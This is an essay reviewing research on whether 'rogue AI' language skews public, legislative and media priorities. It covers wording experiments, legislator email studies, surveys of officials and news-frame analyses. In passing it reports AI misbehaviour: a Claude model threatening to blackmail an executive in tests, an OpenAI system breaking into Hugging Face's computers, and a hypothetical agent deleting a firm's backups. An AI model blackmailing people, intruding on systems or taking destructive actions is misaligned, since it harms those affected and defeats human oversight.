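The first two rows concern the complaint that human-like language shifts blame from companies to machines. Participants read about accidents, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies, and ranked the user, the company and the AI system by responsibility. The wording seems to have made little difference to whom they blamed. This is evidence against the complaint, at least for ordinary accidents that people read about once.

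The result on loss of control is weaker for language models alone, with a factor of only 1.94, than when the data are pooled. The language model result is more relevant here because worries about rogue AI are much more often about language models than about film recommendations. Agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale among people who read the human-like version and by 0.41 among those who read the plainer one. The difference, if real, is small but in the direction critics would expect.

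The researchers asked different questions before and after the readings, so the fall in both groups doesn't mean that the readings reassured people. Before reading, people considered fairly mild statements, such as that AI systems can influence opinions. Afterwards, they considered whether humans might be unable to turn advanced systems off. Fewer people would agree with the second statement even if their views had stayed the same.

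Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect researchers expect. Hou and her colleagues assumed that a real effect on the five-point questions would typically be about half a point, a large effect for a change of wording. As a check, they repeated the analysis with half that figure. The factor for language models and loss of control fell to 1.09, which is almost no evidence either way. Only two of the thirteen measures for language models still favored no effect, compared with seven in the main analysis, and none switched to favoring an effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human-like wording doesn't greatly change people's views in one sitting, but much weaker evidence against a small change.

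#### The "Doomsday" reading

The researchers gave 97 participants a "Doomsday" packet to check that a single reading could change anyone's views. The packet contained the condensed version of Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 paper, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on tests in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

This packet did change some views. Participants' opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of over 147,000 in favor of a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of about 37. In the four other groups, both measures rose slightly.

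The effect on fear of losing control is less clear. The researchers compared the Doomsday group's answers before and after reading and got an inconclusive result, with a factor of 1.47 in favor of no change. But that comparison is hard to interpret because the questions changed. Comparing the groups after reading may be more informative, since they all answered the same questions then. The Doomsday group averaged 3.07, compared with 2.88 and 2.81 for the two groups that read about language models and 2.49 and 2.44 for those that read about recommendation systems. These differences, which the researchers did not test, tentatively suggest that what people read about mattered more than whether the text used human-like language.

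Nobody rewrote the Doomsday packet in plainer language, so its effect can't be attributed to its vocabulary. A reader who learns that a model threatened blackmail might reasonably trust safety testing less because of the threat itself, even if the report describes it drily.

Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading. The researchers used an AI model to count the human-like phrases and checked a sample of its work. They report "strong evidence" that Doomsday readers used more of these phrases afterwards, but the Bayes factor they print is 2.671. That is weak evidence on their own scale, and they call a slightly larger factor, 2.893, "weak" in the same part of the paper. The pictures shown before and after reading also differed. Unless the figure is a misprint, the experiment gives little support to the idea that alarming texts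 teach readers to talk about AI as if it were human.

### Do warnings of catastrophe reduce other worries?

Talk of rogue AI may make people more afraid of it without making them less concerned about anything else. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the public's concern about one replaces its concern about the other. They ran three online experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third with 4,800 Americans.

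In each experiment, one group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group saw headlines about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about survival changed these ratings. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they made many comparisons, and any of them could have produced a striking result by luck. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

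| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
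| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about survival made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings for present harms also rose slightly, although only the rise in the first study is clear after the adjustment. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

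Only the second study showed any sign of substitution. People who had read about threats to survival rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third study, which was larger and used the same question, ratings rose slightly, but the change could easily be chance. The earlier drop therefore looks more like chance than a real effect, though a third measurement would be useful.

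People were also more worried about present harms to begin with. In the third study, every group, including people shown headlines about extinction, rated AI as both more able and more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present ...". This allows for distraction in particular circumstances, some of which the experiments could have missed. The present harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss include bias, misinformation and job losses. These overlap with misuse and with some badly chosen goals, like the one in the healthcare software, but they don't include flattery. The ratings in the table also let people report more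 worry about everything at once, without having to decide what to do less of.

### Which warnings might move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Mobilization matters because people can believe in a danger without acting on it, and officials may notice only those who write letters or change their votes. The result is not what one would expect if talk of rogue AI unbalanced regulation through public pressure.

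Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death. They also underestimate how fast exponential growth is, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic. And they engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, which is hard with a takeover by machines. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and the message test doesn't show which, if any, is correct.

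Public concern about losing control of AI seems to be common but not very pressing. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about it. But in their own 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked low on the public's list of important problems, behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

The same paper reports that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite well-publicized warnings from scientists. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides connected with chatbots. The timing fits the availability heuristic, though it doesn't prove that the reports caused the searches. In this case, the memorable story was about a product in ordinary use. Critics who expect failures of ordinary products to go unnoticed because they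 are dull may be underestimating how much attention one family's story can attract.

The paper openly aims to persuade at least some of the public to demand policies that reduce AI risk, and two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation. All four regard extinction as a real possibility, so they had no obvious reason to hope that messages about it would fail. They were, however, looking for messages that would work, and they argue for changing the campaign's strategy. Their test measured which themes might rouse people, not which dangers people consider likely or want regulators to prepare for. A theme that did poorly can therefore still describe a danger that many people believe in.

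A news story about a rogue system also differs from a campaign about extinction. The story might describe a program that leaves its test environment and deletes some files, which threatens nobody's survival and may be much easier for readers to imagine than extinction. The poor performance of extinction messages therefore doesn't show that the word "rogue" has no effect on readers.

### An experiment on "rogue"

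None of these experiments varied the word "rogue". Hou and colleagues varied human-like language, but their neutral explainers described models that "think" and "understand", not models that desert or rebel. They also note that few controlled experiments have measured how language affects people's views of AI. Hoes and Gilardi changed the subject of the headlines and deliberately kept the style constant, so their results don't show the effect of vocabulary.

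The experiments on wording and headlines also measured the effect of only one short exposure, whereas someone who follows the news may see "rogue" dozens of times a year. Repetition might strengthen the association between AI and mutiny, or it might weaken the word until it means little more than "faulty". An effect too small to detect in a few hundred people could still matter across millions of voters.

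A direct test could use an invented incident. In it, a company tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to free up storage space, and the agent deletes the company's only backups. The fault lies in the instruction, which didn't specify what to keep. Participants would all read the same article about the incident, except for the headline and first sentence. The agent "goes rogue" in one version, "malfunctions" in another and "deletes backups" in the third.

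Because "goes rogue" and "malfunctions" don't mean the same thing, half of each version's readers would also learn the exact instruction and why the agent acted as it did. If "rogue" affected only readers who lacked this explanation, the word would be misleading them about the facts, and journalists could fix this by explaining the cause. If it also affected readers who knew the cause, the critics would have much stronger evidence that the word itself distorts judgment.

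After reading, participants would divide 100 hours of an inspector's time among four tasks: looking for hidden goals, checking instructions and targets, testing for flattery, and preventing criminal use. Because the total is fixed, participants could give more time to one task only by taking it from another. They would also rate their concern about each failure separately, to show whether concern about several had risen at once. If the critics are right, people who read "goes rogue" would give more time to hidden goals and less to instructions, even though a bad instruction caused the damage.

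The experiment would have to be large. If "goes rogue" raised the average time for hidden goals from 25 hours to 28, and the answers had a standard deviation of 20 hours, researchers would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing three headlines, each with and without the explanation, would therefore take about 4,200 people. Hou and colleagues had between 162 and 191 in each of their main groups.

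Researchers should use several incidents, in case the result is specific to lost backups, and question the same people again a few weeks later. They should also ask participants to explain in their own words why the agent did what it did, to find out how many took "goes rogue" to imply a mutiny. Repeating the experiment with legislators' staff would be worthwhile, because they have more say than most newspaper readers over what goes into a bill.

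## Studies of what gets legislators' attention

A story that alarms a newspaper reader may affect a legislator differently, because legislators have staff and party loyalties and must defend their voting records. Few researchers have tested this, partly because legislators are hard to recruit.

### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, Purdue University political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people (*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, 2023). They randomly sent each legislator one of six versions of a message. Some versions told a story, such as the growing competition between the US and China, or the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered more neutral expert information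 with a fact sheet. Some emphasized AI's economic and geopolitical effects, and others its social and ethical ones. A control email gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

The researchers counted a legislator as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI, or attended it. Engagement was 30% higher among legislators who received a story than among those who received the control email. In both parties, expert information drew about as much engagement as stories, and ethical themes drew about as much as economic ones.

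The 30% is a relative increase, so its practical size depends on how many legislators would have responded anyway. If 10% of the control group had engaged, the stories would have raised that to 13%, or about 219 more people if every legislator in the country had received one. If only 2% had engaged, the stories would have raised that to 2.6%, or about 44 more people. The increase may also be partly due to the study's design, since the control email had no story or fact sheet to click on. The comparison between stories and expert information doesn't have this problem.

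A click takes almost no effort and may come from a curious staff member rather than the legislator. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but someone who attends may still vote against every AI bill. The experiment therefore shows which messages got a few minutes of an office's time, but not which failures the office wanted the law to address.

The email study gives some reason to doubt that legislators find ordinary failures too dull. The arrest of Robert Williams involved a flawed product in everyday police work, and emails on social and ethical themes like this one did about as well as emails on rivalry with China. But the study didn't compare either with stories about rogue systems, which might have drawn more clicks.

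### A story that put legislators off

In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) measured opinions about childcare instead of clicks. In 2019 they invited 7,387 state legislators to take a survey, and they analyzed the answers of 623. One group read a story about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who needed affordable care for their two children so that Alisha could go back to work, but couldn't find it. The story ended with an argument for state support. A second group read only the argument, a third read the argument and a shortened story, and a fourth read nothing.

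Legislators who read the story were less willing to advocate for the policies than those who read nothing, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, although the researchers had expected the story to help. Advocating meant discussing a policy with colleagues, introducing it for debate or asking a staffer for a brief. Readers of the story also agreed more with arguments against state support, by 0.42 points. Agreement with arguments in favor fell more among Republicans than among Democrats. Support for the policies themselves fell by 0.27 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

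These effects are small compared with the gap of almost three points between the parties' support for the policies. Winett and colleagues also made many comparisons, and the P value for willingness to advocate was 0.044, just below the usual threshold. The evidence that the story backfired is stronger for the legislators' beliefs, where the story also did worse than the plain argument.

The same story had increased support among the general public that autumn, so experiments on the public are an unreliable guide to how legislators will react. Winett and colleagues suggest that many legislators had already dealt with childcare bills and had their own records in mind. They also suspect that the story's emphasis on equity put off conservatives.

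AI was a newer subject in 2021, and Schiff and Schiff found that legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to respond to their emails. As legislators take sides on AI, they may start to resist stories about it, as legislators did with the childcare story. The two experiments are also compatible without such a change, since a legislator can open a story out of curiosity and like its message less after reading it.

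### Whether the public leads Congress

Public alarm could also reach legislators gradually, through what people talk about. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff looked for this effect in Twitter posts from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He then used keywords to identify three frames: innovation (economic growth), competition (rivalry with China), and ethics (which included bias, human rights and safety).

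Schiff used time-series models to compare the groups' weekly totals. These models account for the tendency of busy weeks to follow one another, then test whether the remaining ups and downs in one series match those in another. The table shows how many more tweets Congress sent in weeks when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical fluctuation.

| Frame | Congress's average tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | P value |
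|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

These models compare tweets from the same week, so they can't show whose tweets rose first. When Schiff reversed the comparison, a rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public, and he treats this contrast as a sign that influence runs mainly from the public to Congress. But the P values in the two directions are almost identical, 0.003 and 0.002, as one would expect if both models had detected the same tendency for the two groups' tweets to rise in the same weeks. Congress sent about seven AI tweets a week and the public about 31,000, so a few extra tweets are a much larger percentage increase for Congress.

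A second set of models gives better evidence of which group tweets about AI first, because it uses each group's tweets from the previous two weeks to predict the other groups' later tweets. In these models, a burst of public tweets about AI tended to come before a rise in Congress's tweets, but not the reverse. The public's tweets accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's tweets.

Public attention can rise before legislators' attention without causing it. If a new product excited hobbyists at once and reached members of Congress a week later, the public would appear to lead even if no member had read a tweet. Schiff warns that outside events like this could explain some of the results.

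Schiff considered whether the public might have a special influence on ethical questions, since people experience the harms directly, but found no sign of one. The public may still have had some influence on ethics. The estimate for ethics is positive but uncertain, and judging by the P values, the gap between it and the estimate for innovation could easily be chance.

Congress became interested in ethics anyway. The ethics frame's share of members' AI tweets grew from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while its share of the public's AI tweets grew only from about 5–6% to 8%. Members evidently got most of this interest from somewhere other than the public's tweets, so the words that experts, campaigners and colleagues use with legislators may matter more than the words ordinary people use.

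The study has limits as evidence about rogue AI. People who tweet with the hashtag "#AI" are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most voters, the data end three years before ChatGPT's release, and safety was only one of many topics within the ethics frame.

### From attention to the text of a bill

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines a 2019 Idaho bill that changed along with its supporters' description of the problem. The bill covered software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first presented the bill as a remedy for unfairness, and it required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents replied that biased algorithms were a theoretical problem. Supporters then began to stress transparency, arguing that people at least needed to see inside the "black box". The legislature removed the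 bias requirement, kept a right to inspect the software's documents and data, and passed the bill unanimously.

The new description only partly explains the outcome, because lawmakers also doubted that anyone could prove software free of bias. Still, the episode shows that lawmakers can neglect a failure even when fears of rogue AI play no part. A dispute over racial bias led them to drop a requirement aimed at a failure much like that of the healthcare software. In Colorado in 2021, a similar dispute led to a party-line vote on a bill about insurers' use of AI, though that bill passed.

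Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Given two statements, 73% chose the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over one that played those risks down. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, so legislators interested in AI may be overrepresented.

Talk of catastrophe can also reach draft legislation. Extinction was the weakest theme in Trippenbach and colleagues' test on the public, but the campaign group ControlAI has had some success raising it in the British Parliament. The group began briefing members in September 2024 on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Over 100 members had backed its campaign by February 2026, according to the group's own account, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports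 that two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft to a cybersecurity bill.

This is better evidence than a count of clicks that attention can lead to drafting, but the campaigners did not brief a comparison group of members in drier language, so personal meetings may have mattered more than the theme. Proposing an amendment is also much easier than passing one. In an older survey of Capitol Hill, Punchbowl News' *Canvass AI*, most respondents said their member of Congress thought it important to prioritize legislation on AI's risks, but only 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year.

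### How officials rank the risks

If talk of rogue AI has distorted officials' priorities, we would expect them to rank loss of control near the top of AI's dangers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) provides the best recent evidence, a survey of 111 national security practitioners. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years.

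Each respondent chose what they saw as the three greatest threats that AI poses to national security. Of the respondents, 72% chose misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% chose automated disinformation. Security weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39%. Unlike the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, respondents had to leave some worries out because they could choose only three.

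The same people gave a median estimate of 33% for the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, although the middle half of their answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Of those who answered both questions about catastrophe, 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. They evidently feared loss of control without ranking it above misuse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one worry has crowded out the other. Their main complaint about defenses against AI threats was slow response, which 59% named as a significant gap.

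Flattery and badly chosen goals are not among the four leading threats. Their absence could reflect the neglect that critics describe, but a question about national security would make people think of hostile states before overly agreeable chatbots. People whose careers involve foreign adversaries may also rank misuse higher than officials in health or consumer protection would.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, so the sample may overrepresent people who already considered AI important. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey. Only 17% of the respondents with government experience had worked in Congress, so the results describe the executive branch much better than the legislature.

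AI experts gave a broadly similar answer to a wider question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose three areas of concern for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The percentages are lower partly because the experts had so many options. These results make the security officials' emphasis on misuse look reasonable.

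Local politicians have more everyday concerns about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed just over 500 elected officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Across the two surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% misinformation and 59% political polarization. Stricter data privacy was the most popular policy in the surveys, with 80% in favor. The officials were asked about each effect separately, so the results don't show which one they thought most urgent.

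Support for regulating AI rose from 56% in the first survey to 74% in the second. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and Hatz and colleagues consider it a likely cause, though they can't rule out others. A product that officials could try for themselves may have raised support more than any change in vocabulary. Even so, 52% of respondents felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs, so they may depend more on how other people describe it.

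None of these surveys shows how officials reacted to the "rogue AI" headlines of summer 2026. The national security survey closed on July 15, just before news broke that an OpenAI system had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Repeating the survey with the same people would show whether loss of control has since moved up their list and, if so, what it has displaced.

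## News coverage and the advice given to journalists

The critics assume that people often read about AI systems that rebel or slip out of control. Researchers have measured how much AI news concerns danger, but mostly with articles from before 2026. Some critics of the coverage are already telling reporters which words to avoid, without waiting for better figures.

### Danger in AI news before 2026

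Worry about losing control of AI appeared in newspapers long before ChatGPT. In a 2017 paper, Fast and Horvitz studied 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports that Fast and Horvitz found growing concern about losing control, but also hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) adds that they saw the discussion become much more optimistic from 2010. Fear of losing control therefore grew while coverage as a whole became more hopeful.

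Ryazanov and colleagues studied news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, which makes their work a useful baseline for later coverage. They collected articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. After removing duplicates and irrelevant pages, they had 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

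Ryazanov and colleagues then used a method called frame semantics. In this method, a "frame" is a type of situation with a fixed set of roles, which is narrower than what Entman meant by the word. Particular words evoke each frame. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" evokes the Warning frame, with the artists as the speaker and the use of such images as the topic. A program labeled every frame in the 49,120 sentences, about 420,000 frames in all. The researchers picked out 19 frames related to danger and compared how often these occurred before and after the release.

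Danger frames rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% of all frames to 2.19%. The table shows the frames that changed most and some of the more violent ones. The percentages for individual frames come from the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Frame | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warning | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Risky situation | 0.24% | 0.44% |
| Being at risk | 0.22% | 0.31% |
| Predicament | 0.20% | 0.12% |
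| Killing | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| Catastrophe | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Weapon | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Attack | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| All 19 danger frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |

Warnings and the two frames about risk account for the whole rise. The other 16 frames barely changed as a group, and none of the four violent ones in the table changed by more than chance could explain. News about AI contained more warnings and talk of risk, but there was no clear increase in coverage of weapons and disasters.

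The share of articles with at least one danger frame also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that increase may be due to articles mentioning AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), which gave each article more chances to include such a frame. The amount of coverage changed far more than its content did. The sites published about 132 articles on AI a month at first and 842 later, and the number of danger frames rose from 861 to 8,146. Someone who read the news without looking for AI would have come across much more talk of danger, mainly because the sites covered AI so much more often.

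A danger frame doesn't show what the danger is or whether AI is causing it, since an article may describe AI as protection against some other threat. Two members of the team therefore read 400 of the sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift largely to specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Reports of chatbots harming users' mental health also appeared.

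The growth in alarm after ChatGPT's release was largely about misuse, one of the failures that talk of rogue AI supposedly crowds out. The other main cause was warnings about unspecified "AI risks". These roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the sentences about danger, and readers may have taken them to mean whatever they already feared. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, stayed at about 1.9%.

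Over the same year, sentences that describe AI in human-like terms, as thinking, knowing or speaking, fell from 3.22% to 2.33% of those mentioning AI, although their number rose from 190 to 1,011. The fall may largely reflect the decline of one cliché, in which a site asks what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70. The two readers also agreed on only about six in ten of these sentences. One, a computer scientist, tended to see established technical terms where the other, a social scientist, saw AI described as having a mind. Still, mentions of danger became more common as human-like language became less so, so journalists can evidently write about AI's dangers without describing it as human-like.

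The study left out newspapers behind paywalls, such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which legislators' staff may be especially likely to read. Its searches covered descriptions of AI thinking or talking, but not deserting or rebelling, so it provides no earlier figure for "rogue".

### Three arguments about how to describe AI

Anthis and colleagues worked with far more text, but they wanted to map how people describe AI, not to measure alarm. They analyzed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. They used software to group words that appear in similar contexts into topics, and then discussed those topics with people who work in AI. They held 57 interviews (30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023) with 44 people.

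They found three main arguments. The first is about method: whether AI is a set of rules that experts design from the top down or something that emerges when companies train ever larger systems. The second is about mind, with views ranging from AI as an ordinary tool to AI as a humanlike coworker or companion. The third, which they call morality, is about how people should use AI, and especially whether to slow its development or speed it up.

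Calling AI "rogue" implies that it has a mind, while calling for AI development to slow down is a moral position. A person can hold the second view without the first, though people often assume that they go together. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good clickbait, but also reports sympathetically on researchers who want a slowdown. Dropping "rogue" would therefore not necessarily weaken the case for the laws that critics associate with it.

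Anthis and colleagues also describe interviewees using these frames to keep up with the news, explain their work to friends and colleagues, weigh competing priorities, and decide who was responsible for AI's effects. They expect nuanced positions to be hard to promote because people tend to fall back on a few familiar frames. A story about a machine that rebelled is easy to pass on and seems to settle who was responsible.

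### How common is "rogue"?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often "rogue" appeared in 2026 headlines, so the evidence is only impressions. Salvaggio (2026), in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, refers to "hundreds of breathless headlines" after the break-in at Hugging Face that July. In the Columbia Journalism Review, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli reports losing count of such stories. Both writers dislike the word, which may make them more likely to notice it.

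The coverage was also more mixed than these remarks imply. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, from August 8, opens by suggesting that every leading model seemed to have broken free and attacked somebody. Seven weeks later the same site published *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (O'Brien, 2026), an opinion piece whose summary blames "evaluation flaws, not rogue models". In July the press critic Bode thought the tone had begun to soften after about a week, once reporters had time to look into what happened (*AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*). But by September Bode was complaining that the press had spent weeks telling people that software had gained human-like awareness and was about to kill everyone (*Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*).

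A simple search of headlines for "rogue" would overcount, because it would include the headlines of Salvaggio and Moody, who both deny that AI systems go rogue. Researchers would have to separate headlines that use the word seriously from those that mock it. They would also have to divide the count by the total number of headlines about AI, because that total can grow sixfold in a year.

No study seems to compare coverage of rogue AI with coverage of sycophancy, chatbot harm and misuse. The closest is *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares the AI risks that news outlets emphasize in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It came out before the incidents of 2026, so it can't show whether they displaced coverage of other risks. Ryazanov and colleagues offer a partial comparison, in which fraud received a good deal of coverage but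 sycophancy wasn't a category.

The notes to *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026), an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us with Salvaggio, argue that the story of an all-powerful AI, and the rules that technology companies propose in response, make it harder for people to push for remedies for generative AI's existing harms. Researchers could test whether this story displaces news coverage of those harms by sorting articles about AI from before and after July 2026 by the kind of failure they describe.

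The critics would need to look at the number of stories on each subject as well as its share of coverage. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month about AI, 20 of them about fraud, and then adds 100 about rogue systems. Fraud's share falls from 20% to 10%, but the newspaper still runs 20 stories about it. The critics would have a stronger case if the number of fraud stories fell to 10.

### What reporters have been told

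On September 23, 2026, the Associated Press, a news agency whose stylebook many other newsrooms follow, posted a reminder that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". It told journalists to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that a month earlier, someone had asked the agency to ban "hallucinate" because it was inaccurate and friendly to the industry.

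The reminder doesn't cover the word "rogue", so a reporter could follow it exactly and still write that a system went rogue. The word doesn't have to imply intent, as in "rogue wave". In advice that Navaroli quotes, the agency also tells reporters to explain what a system does and how well, who built it, and who could be affected. This may do more to draw attention to the neglected failures. It would have helped a reporter cover the healthcare software that underestimated how ill Black patients were, because that story was entirely about how well the software worked and for whom.

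*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected objections to the reminder from people at AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style guide should make such confident claims about metaphysics. Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that AI systems clearly do think, and that a definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes systems that can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an Associated Press film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He argued that people often use words for mental states without meaning them literally, and that a style guide should distinguish these uses from literal ones.

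All three work for companies that sell AI, but Shevlin's argument doesn't depend on who makes it, or on whether machines think. Mental words are also hard to avoid altogether. *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, contrasts "the system understands the task" with a more neutral version, in which the system "correctly interprets" the request and produces a result, but interpreting is also something people do with their minds.

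In a column, Navaroli answers a reader who had heard about the warning and wanted to know what to do instead. Navaroli describes a young relative who got an iPad onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier vacation that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had "escaped containment". Navaroli advises reporters to ask people who understand the technology, such as statisticians and computer scientists, and to read critics such as Salvaggio and the linguist Emily Bender.

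Salvaggio rejects "rogue" because it hides OpenAI's own choices. According to his essay, the company had removed safeguards and given the models impossible tasks with no way to quit. He suggests "off leash", which is still a metaphor that compares the software to a dog, but it implies an owner who let the dog go. That phrase would lead a regulator to ask about the test conditions. It is less helpful with the impossible tasks, which are closer to a badly specified goal than to a missing restraint.

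He also objects to the phrase "1,200 agents", which appeared in accounts of the incident. The phrase sounds like a crowd of independent machines, but the agents were mostly copies of one model. Readers who picture a crowd may worry about conspiracy rather than about a single flaw repeating 1,200 times.

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) go further and offer a replacement vocabulary. They want writers to describe software by what people build it or use it to do, to give the active role to people, and to avoid metaphors about thinking. The table shows some of their suggestions.

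| Usual wording | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
| Goal | Success condition |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output |
| Chatbot | Conversation simulator |
| Answer | Output |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

They offer no substitutes for emotional words because they think there is no accurate way to describe a computer's feelings. They are wary even of "struggles", as in "ChatGPT struggles with arithmetic". They admit that some of their replacement phrases are clunky and longer than the originals, but think this may be useful if it makes people stop and consider what the software does. They are also open to better replacements for "AI agent".

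### One headline rewritten

TechRadar's headline, "Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?", is a fair test of these rules. Bender and Inie have no entry for "rogue", so a writer has to go back to their principles. The companies should be the ones acting, and the software should be something they use. One result might be:

*Why do AI companies keep breaking into other firms' computers when they test their software?*

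This version is better because it explains what happened, which the original doesn't, and names the people who could have prevented it. It also mentions the tests, so a reader who wants a remedy might think of testing rules before a kill switch. It is 15 words long instead of eight, which an editor would mind, though a reader might not.

But it also suggests that the companies meant to do it. A reader could easily imagine employees hacking a competitor, when the reason for the alarm was that nobody had told the software to attack anyone. The original headline conveyed this, however crudely. A third version keeps it without bringing back the mutiny:

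*Why do AI companies' software tests keep ending in break-ins that nobody ordered?*

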